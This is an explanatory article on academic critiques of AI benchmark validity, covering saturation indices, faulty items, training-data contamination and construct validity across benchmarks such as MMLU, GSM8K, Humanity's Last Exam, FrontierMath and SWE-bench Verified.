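# Academic critiques of AI benchmark validity: saturation, contamination and construct validity

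## What does a benchmark score claim, and what would make the claim valid?

An academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers usually publish it alongside a paper and use it to compare AI models. The tester gives every model the same items, counts the successes and reports a number, most often a percentage. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and researchers, customers and governments use them to judge what AI can do.

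Critics question the inference from a benchmark score to a claim about a model on three grounds. Many older benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the ceiling and the scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Contamination is possible because models learn from enormous quantities of text, which may include the test items, their answers or close variants. A benchmark cited as a test of "reasoning" or "understanding" may also have weak construct validity, meaning that it measures something narrower or different.

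Five benchmarks come up again and again in these disputes:

- MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. It comes from a team at the company OpenAI: Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
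- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to resist a web search. Skilled non-experts with web access got 34% right and experts 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Developers mostly report a harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers. It comes from Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*.
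- SWE-bench Verified is a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real problems that users reported in software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Taking a score apart

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of benchmarks, separates the phenomenon, task, metric and claim that a headline score combines. Its worked example is GSM8K.

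The phenomenon, which psychologists call the "construct", is the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems that take between two and eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. The metric is exact match. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer, six in Beth's case, and ignores the working. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the score, such as "the model can reason".

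The inference from a score to an ability can fail at every step. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions to GSM8K problems reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and exact-match scoring gives those full marks. They also traced the benchmark's difficulty to two skills, interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. Their models also made repeated arithmetic errors, so they gave the models a calculator. Without one, a low score could reflect errors in reading, planning or arithmetic.

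Most of the trouble with benchmark scores lies in what people claim from them, since the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Suppose a model scores 95% on 1,000 grade-school word problems. Saying that it answered 950 of them correctly only records what happened. Saying that it can solve grade-school word problems assumes that the 1,000 are a fair sample of such problems and that the model had not already seen them. Saying that it can reason also assumes that word problems can stand in for reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when its scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

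People move from the narrow claim to the broad one partly because nobody has written down what the broad one means. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) add a stage between the loose idea and the test. They call it the systematized concept, an explicit account of what the idea covers, and observe that machine learning researchers tend to skip it. For "reasoning", this account would have to settle, for instance, whether reproducing a memorised solution counts.

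### An idea from psychological testing

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon the test is meant to measure. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the logic of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

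Many tests don't need construct validity. An employer who gives applicants a block-manipulation test may care only whether the scores predict good work, and can check that later against the work itself. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the 500 words on a list can test them on 50 drawn at random. Construct validity matters when there is neither an outcome that everyone accepts as a standard for checking the scores nor an agreed pool of items to sample from. Anxiety, for example, can't be observed directly, and no list of behaviours covers all of it.

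In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The researcher then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the anxiety interpretation is the whole pattern, including the absence of correlations where theory predicts none. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a "nomological network", and they insist that the tester state it clearly enough for others to reject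 it.

"Reasoning" in a language model is much more like anxiety, which a test measures indirectly, than like spelling, which a test can measure directly. Fixing a reported bug is a less clear case, because if the repair is all that anyone wants, the test item is more or less the thing of interest. Cronbach and Meehl made the same exception for work samples, where the tested behaviour "may be an end in itself", and this is a good part of the appeal of tests built from paid work. The exception no longer applies when someone treats the bug-fixing score as a measure of general engineering skill.

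Forty years later, Messick concluded in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. People who argue about benchmarks often miss this. We can't say whether MMLU is valid without specifying what its scores are supposed to be evidence of.

Messick also divided the ways an interpretation can fail into two kinds. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the phenomenon. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the phenomenon raises or lowers the score. Heavy reading demands in a history test lower the scores of poor readers who know their history, and a language model can similarly lose points by failing to follow a strict output format. Pupils who already know a reading-comprehension passage well get higher scores, as can a model whose training text included a test item.

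Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. A model that scores 95% on GSM8K ten times in a row has a reliable score, but the agreement between runs is no evidence that the score reflects reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high agreement among a test's items may even lower validity. A test made of near-copies of one question, for example, would have high agreement among its items but cover very little.

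### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists once treated the types of validity as separate and interchangeable. Messick unified them under construct validity, and their names now refer to different types of evidence. Five of these types of evidence matter for benchmarks.

A benchmark has content validity if its items cover everything important in the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues write that legal understanding includes giving answers with stipulations and explanations, but MMLU's law items only require the model to pick one of four answers. A high score is therefore decent evidence that the model can recognise the right legal conclusion, but much weaker evidence that it can produce and defend one.

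Ecological validity is how closely a benchmark's tasks and conditions resemble the real setting that the claim is about. Bean and colleagues mention an online shopping benchmark that used requests from real people but a mock-up website. The requests are realistic, but the website may not be, so a claim about real online shopping depends on the results carrying over to real websites.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later performance on something else. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on such problems would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers.

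Researchers assess convergent and discriminant validity by comparing tests with one another. Convergent validity means that tests of the same phenomenon should rank models similarly, and discriminant validity means that tests of different phenomena should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test for both. Benchmarks of social bias often ranked the models quite differently from one another, a failure of convergent validity. Discriminant validity failed for reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, because the two groups agreed with each other about as well as each group agreed internally.

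Cronbach and Meehl noted that when two tests of a concept disagree unexpectedly, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the concept itself. Desai and colleagues likewise caution that "bias" may be several different things, in which case two sound tests of it could disagree.

### Can any dataset stand for general ability?

The current critique of AI benchmarks more or less starts with *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). There were earlier complaints, such as in 2012, when the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff asked whether any botanist wanted the iris and mushroom classifiers that many researchers were competing to improve. But later critics keep returning to the 2021 paper. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, treats it as a central reference point, and Bean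 and colleagues base their definition of a benchmark on it.

In "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", Raji and colleagues argue that AI researchers mistook progress on two famous benchmarks for general progress in vision or language understanding. The benchmarks were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks. The paper compares this mistake to a Sesame Street picture book, the source of its title, in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

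They begin their argument with the history of shared tests, which took hold in the 1980s in speech recognition and machine translation. In those fields the task was itself the practical goal, so judging a test's validity only meant asking whether it resembled the job. A test of language understanding in the abstract can't be judged this way because there is no job to compare it with.

Raji and colleagues then examine how benchmark creators chose what to include. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting eight or nine tasks do not explore pragmatics (how context shapes meaning) or properly cover negation. ImageNet's creators took their categories nearly whole from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers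 had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A bigger collection would still reflect someone's choices, so Raji and colleagues reject expansion as a remedy. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and use other methods, such as audits and close analysis of errors, for broader questions.

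A finite test can support a claim about a larger domain if it samples that domain fairly. For example, testing someone on 50 words drawn at random from a list of 500 supports a claim about the whole list. But nobody can specify the full range of language use from which GLUE's tasks would be a fair sample, so adding more tasks can't establish a claim about "general" ability. That part of the argument seems right, and it has held up over time.

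Cronbach and Meehl also describe another way to support a claim about what a test measures. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on quite different ones, that pattern is some evidence of a shared ability, and Desai and colleagues allow that a single dominant dimension of general ability may drive scores across many benchmarks. A test can also earn trust after a haphazard start. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments, but by the 1950s they would trust the scale over the teachers. A haphazard set of benchmark tasks could in principle earn the same trust, but it would take years of checking scores against other evidence, and ranking models on a leaderboard doesn't involve that checking.

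Some benchmark authors have since made narrower claims. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues described MMLU, whose questions students had gathered from free online sources, as measuring "arbitrary real-world text understanding". In 2025 Phan and colleagues wrote only that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. This claim is far easier to defend, though readers who know only the benchmark's title will expect it to measure more.

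### Where each criticism lands

On a saturated benchmark, the leading models all score within a point or two of the ceiling. Their scores then give little basis for saying which model is better, even if the items are sound and the models have the ability being tested.

Contamination weakens the inference from score to ability. A model that has already seen the problem about Beth's cookies can output "6" without working anything out, and exact-match scoring will still mark it correct. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction the psychologist Harold Gulliksen made about coaching pupils for intelligence tests. The test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves their schoolwork, but it is a poor one if the coaching improves only their test-taking. For models, the corresponding question is whether what they gained from familiar items carries over to new problems.

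A benchmark with weak construct validity may not measure the ability people say it measures. A model could solve every GSM8K problem without having seen any of them before, and clearly beat its rivals, but "reasoning" could still be the wrong word for what it did.

Fixing one of these faults can therefore leave the others in place. Humanity's Last Exam has much harder questions than MMLU, so models again scored well below the maximum. Phan and colleagues also keep a private set of unpublished questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. But a high score is still evidence only of performance on closed-ended academic questions.

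## What is lost when a benchmark saturates?

A benchmark may be called "saturated" when models reach a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items, or when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Either can happen without the other. Five models may all beat the experts but still have clearly different scores, or they may all score close to 60%, well below the experts.

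A score above the human baseline shows only that the model did better on those items than the people who were tested. When the top models' scores bunch together, a customer can't use them to choose between the models, and a researcher may not be able to tell whether next year's model is any better.

### The two senses in the AI Index

The AI Index is a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its 2025 benchmark chapter, *Technical Performance*, describes the older tests MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of short programming exercises) as saturated. It contrasts them with newer tests that models were still failing. The top system scored 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, and AI systems solved 2% of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

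A year later, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at 38.3%, a gain of 30 percentage points, and presented this gain as evidence that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. A top score of 38% isn't saturation in either sense, but the prediction held up well for FrontierMath. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was 31.3% at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026, and OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% for a model that was out by September.

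Scores can still rise on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.). The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own results, as listed by the software company Vellum, show 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with tools for the later Claude Fable 5.1. For Fable 5 without tools, Anthropic reports 57.8%, which is 2.3 points higher than Artificial Analysis's figure. That difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in either set of results.

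Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter also says that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These figures are each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 100% means level with people. Raw scores were much lower, and the leader in the chapter's February 2026 ranking solved 76.8% of the problems. A news article, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), repeated the jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent" without mentioning the baseline, and most readers would conclude that models now fix nearly every bug in the set. The 2024 figure also doesn't fit the 2025 chapter, which gave a raw score of 71.7% on SWE-bench for that year. For 71.7% to be 60% of the human baseline, the baseline would have to be above 100%, so the two editions must draw on different results.

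### An index of lost resolution

The most systematic study of the second sense is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable, and stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not near that ceiling. Its definition of saturation leaves out human baselines, partly because good ones are often unavailable.

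They then calculate a saturation index for each benchmark from a snapshot of its leaderboard:

1. Take the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, as fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Replace the number of items, n, with a smaller "effective size", N = n^α. They set α at 0.5, which makes N the square root of n.
3. Compute the standard error of the gap between the two models, √(s₁(1 − s₁)/N + s₅(1 − s₅)/N). This estimates how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of N items to another.
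4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R.
5. Compute the index, S = exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large.

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Akhtar and colleagues take the unusual step of shrinking the item count because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items. At full size, those benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated.

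The choice of α matters a great deal. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%:

| α | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 points | 0.05 | 0.998 | very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | high |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 4.9 | practically 0 | very low |

With α at 1, the textbook calculation, the two-point gap is nearly five standard errors, so the first model is clearly better on this kind of item. With α at 0.5, the benchmark counts as highly saturated on the same scores.

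Real benchmarks show the same effect. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. Its saturation index is 0.92, and the gap is within the noise even by the textbook calculation, so the top models are indistinguishable on this benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between first and fifth was 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22, which counts as low saturation. Yet that gap is almost nine standard errors when all 2,500 items are counted and only 1.23 with the reduced item count, which is below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues give as the usual threshold for telling two models apart.

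Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29, or nearly half, had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. That count depends heavily on α, a parameter of the saturation index that the team set to 0.5 as a compromise. When the team raised α to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Raising α can only lower the index, and MATH-500, one of the 14, would drop to about 0.14. The ranking from most to least saturated was largely stable (a correlation of 0.92), so it is much more trustworthy than the count.

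The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose creators regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 because its top models have similar scores, but those scores are only about 79%.

### Why some benchmarks last longer

Larger test sets went with less saturation. Some of this is built into the formula, since more items shrink the standard error and the same gap then gives a lower index. But larger test sets are still worth using, because a small test can't resolve small differences. For example, the corrected version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI released in June 2026 has 338 problems, of which 295 are in Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That leaves 43 for Tier 4. If both scores are on that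 version, Claude Fable 5's 88% is 38 problems and GPT-6 Astra's 98% is 42. The ten-point lead is then a difference of four problems, or about 1.7 standard errors by the textbook calculation.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is mixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant in the simple comparison, but in a regression that included the other properties, age and test size had the most consistent associations with saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that models have had more years to improve since an older test was released.

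Many benchmark creators keep their items private in the hope that the test will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise creators not to rely on secrecy alone. But they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. With four, even a fairly large benefit could easily go unnoticed, so the study doesn't show that private test sets are useless. FrontierMath adds one more case. Its problems are unpublished, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* states, and the top score on Tier 4 still went from 31.3% to 98% in under a year. (OpenAI, which reported the 98%, supports the project.)

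There is no strong reason to expect a private test set to prevent saturation. Keeping the answers secret stops models from memorising them, which makes a high score better evidence of mathematical ability, but models can still saturate the test by getting better at mathematics.

Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation somewhat better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The study's examples include ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that had stayed unsaturated for years. That has since changed, at least for the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

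### Faulty items and the real ceiling

A model that answers every question on a test correctly scores 100% only if every item is sound. If a stored answer is wrong, the model loses the mark for solving that problem correctly. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and another model can beat it only by giving some of the same wrong answers. Near that score, differences between models may reflect the faulty items more than ability.

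Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for a way to find suspicious items first. They start from an assumption implicit in any average score, that one underlying ability explains how models do on the whole test. If so, a more able model should be more likely to get each item right, and models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern. Using between 40 and 91 models per benchmark, the team calculated how well results on each item correlated with results on the other items, and picked out the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. Reviewers, most of them specialists such as doctors for the medical questions, then checked those items by hand.

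Reviewers need to check suspicious items by hand, because a good item can look suspicious if it needs a different skill from the rest. On GSM8K, reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 suspicious items (84%) were faulty, the highest share among the nine benchmarks.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index misreports the study by Truong and colleagues. It lists "error rates" ranging from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, as if two in five GSM8K items were invalid. But its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which means the share of 50 pre-selected suspect items that turned out to be faulty. The percentages also appear to be wrong. One item in 50 is 2%, so every possible share is an even percentage, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues print the number of faulty items beside each bar of their own chart, and the Index seems to have copied those counts and added percent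 signs. The 42% for GSM8K is really 42 faulty items among the 50 suspects.

For GSM8K as a whole, the study uses labels from an earlier audit, which marked 88 of 997 items (8.8%) as invalid. (The team's own summary for the Stanford AI Lab describes the same 88 items as an error rate of up to 5%, which doesn't match.) A flawless model that lost the mark on all 88 would score 91%. The actual ceiling is probably a bit higher, since a model can guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question. The new method also found 16 faults that the audit had missed.

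In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K items, Truong and colleagues judged a much higher share, about 30, to be invalid. Roughly 28 of these were errors by one automatic grader used on a public leaderboard. Only about one had a wrong stored answer and one an ambiguous question. For an item whose answer was seven dollars, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Such errors come from the scoring program, so another tester could use the same questions and avoid them. They can still badly distort a ranking, because some models usually write the decimals. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the revision and second after it.

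FrontierMath had a larger share of faulty items, but correcting them changed the rankings less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems. After the corrections, every model's score rose and the order stayed similar, so the original test had ranked models reasonably well but understated their performance. The rise from 31.3% to 88% on Tier 4 can't be attributed entirely to progress, because the problems were corrected between the two scores.

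### When saturation means mastery

Saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is valid and the top scores are close to the highest achievable score, the models can do the task, which is why Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. A teacher whose pupils all spell the 50 test words correctly can't use the test to rank them, but has learned that they can spell. This argument seems right for narrow claims. If models solve every sound problem in GSM8K without having seen any of them before, there is little left to learn about their ability to solve grade-school word problems.

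The top models' remaining errors are the first place to look when judging whether models have mastered a task or the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. If nearly all of those errors are on faulty items, the models have reached the benchmark's real ceiling. Errors on sound items mean the models haven't mastered the task, even if their scores are close together. Because an average can hide a weakness, it also helps to check whether the errors cluster in one topic or type of problem.

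Another check is to add new items of the same kind and difficulty. If the top models' scores then differ clearly, the old test was too small. If they all get nearly all the new items right, that is good evidence of mastery and helps rule out memorised answers.

A plateau well below 100% is more suspect, especially when old models reach it too. The 2026 AI Index includes an example, TaxEval, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 77.1%, but a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74.5%, level with models more than a year newer. Models may have barely improved at tax, or faulty questions or inconsistent grading may be lowering every model's score. Only an audit of the questions and grading could settle which.

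A harder test can reveal differences between models that the old one didn't show. MMLU-Pro offers ten answer options per question where MMLU has four, and puts more weight on reasoning. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. The wider gap doesn't disprove mastery of MMLU, because the models may have been equally good at its questions and unequal at more demanding ones. By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro were within about four points of one another.

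A benchmark that can't rank the best models may still be useful for weaker ones. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. By 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it, a 142-fold reduction, according to Stanford HAI. MMLU could still measure that change when its scores did little to distinguish the leading models.

Epoch AI has tried two ways to compare leading models that score near the maximum on existing benchmarks. The first combines many benchmarks into a single index, so that the result doesn't depend on any one test's maximum score. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the top three models scored 166, 164 and 162 on this index in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, so a single score still hides differences that might matter to a customer.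 The second is FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Any solution is a new mathematical result, whether or not it helps rank the models. But with only 68 problems, each is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so close rivals will again be hard to separate.

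## How much of a high score comes from having seen the test?

A model's score can overstate its ability if the model trained on the test's questions and answers or close variants of them, or if its developers kept adjusting their methods until the score rose. Such adjustments can inflate a score even if the model never trained on a test item, so they aren't contamination.

Bug-fixing benchmarks are especially likely to end up in training data, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*. Developers train models on recent snapshots of public code, and any snapshot made after programmers fixed a bug contains the fix. In six such benchmarks, more than half of the fixes were still in the projects' code.

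Many developers search their training text for runs of words that also appear in a benchmark, and delete the matches. This search catches copies but misses translations, paraphrases and word problems with new names and numbers. Such variants can end up in the training text without anyone intending to cheat. A teacher might reword a problem for a homework site, or a developer might have one model write practice problems for another without knowing that the first model had seen the test.

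Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, tested whether exposure to one wording of a task helps with another. Each programming task had four answer options, and the correct one was arbitrary, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. A version scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose answers it had seen, and 3.2 to 10.3 points higher on paraphrases of those tasks. Rewording a question therefore doesn't cancel the benefit of having seen it, but these figures don't show how inflated real benchmark scores are, because models can often solve real test questions unaided.

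Tuning can raise a score even if the model never trains on test text. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, tests each on 1,000 GSM8K problems and releases the one with the highest score. If every version has a true accuracy of 90% on such problems and their scores differ only by independent chance, the highest score will average nearly 92%. Few engineers would call this cheating, and a filter that searches the training data for test text would not detect it.

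### Writing a matching test

The most direct check is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. Human writers wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model, and the team initially kept them unpublished. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models scored lower on them at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

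The main confounder is difficulty, because a slightly harder test would also lower scores. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people had 15 minutes per test and solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, but that is too few people to rule out a small difference in difficulty. The uneven drops among models with similar GSM8K scores are more convincing, since a harder test should have lowered all their scores. GSM8K's faulty items would, if anything, hide a drop, because they lower the old score.

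A fresh test measures the combined effect of copies, variants and tuning, but can't separate them. Zhang and colleagues looked for copies by measuring the probability each model assigned to the original GSM8K text. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more on the fresh test, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it using synthetic examples of reasoning steps, and Zhang's team suspects that these leaked information about the solutions. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data.

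### Completing a question from a fragment

Another method is to give a model the start of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the last 40% of the text. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

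The main confounder is that a model can guess some endings without having seen the problem. Given the first 80% of each problem from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, the same Qwen model completed five of 30 exactly. Given 60%, it completed none, so completing a shorter fragment is better evidence of exposure. Completion also doesn't show how much exposure raised the score, because the model might have solved some of the problems it can recite without having seen them.

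The contamination had already misled researchers about training methods. Several teams had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded random or wrong answers, but the same procedure did little for Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the training on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, which suggests that the earlier gains came largely from recalling MATH-500 answers.

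### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have trained on a question that first appeared after its training data ended. If it does worse on these newer questions than on older ones, it may have done well on the older ones because it had seen them. But the newer questions may also be harder, easier or about other subjects.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the result also depends on how the questions are written. The team had a model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months, then tested eight models with known training cutoffs, including the one that wrote the questions. Average accuracy was 2.19 points higher on questions from after the cutoff. Training on older papers can't explain higher scores on newer ones, so something else about the questions must have changed. When the team instead made fill-in-the-blank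 questions from the abstracts of the same papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models. On a similar set built from an earlier benchmark's papers, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Earlier researchers had also reported a drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, but it disappeared when the team had a model rewrite the problems.

If a model's score doesn't drop on questions from after its training cutoff, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the source material. This evidence is even weaker for new models, because few questions date from after their cutoffs. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, reports that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones, but GPT-5.4 had only three such later items.

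### The size of the effect in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has the newest measurements, covering 20 benchmarks and four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The input contained no part of those questions, so the models weren't just completing a question with a predictable ending. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval this way, in one case copying a typing error from the original.

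The study then recalculated every score with zero credit for the items that the model had reproduced:

| Base model | Average score | After zero credit | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the 16.6 points are not all inflation, because giving no credit for questions a model can recite treats it as if it would otherwise have failed them all. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of questions it didn't recite, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. If the two groups are equally hard, exposure added around 5 points to its GSM8K score, a small part of the 74 that the adjustment removes. That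 estimate is probably too low, because a model that can recite four fifths of a test may well have trained on the rest too.

For *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks and had a model judge whether the results contained them. They flagged 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 45% in MMLU and 24% in MMLU-Pro. Ten models averaged 85% on the flagged MMLU questions and 75% on the others. Having seen the questions may explain part of that gap, but many flagged questions came from study aids for student exams and may be easier. On TruthfulQA, the models did slightly worse on the flagged questions.

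A question being online also doesn't prove that a model trained on it, and the search missed many questions that people could find by hand. It flagged almost none of the questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Yet *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta had estimated contamination might have raised Llama 3's HellaSwag score by up to 14 points.

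### The SWE-bench audits

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created and which had become a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash knew the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or details of the task description. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the share of the 500 tasks that each model had memorised remains unknown.

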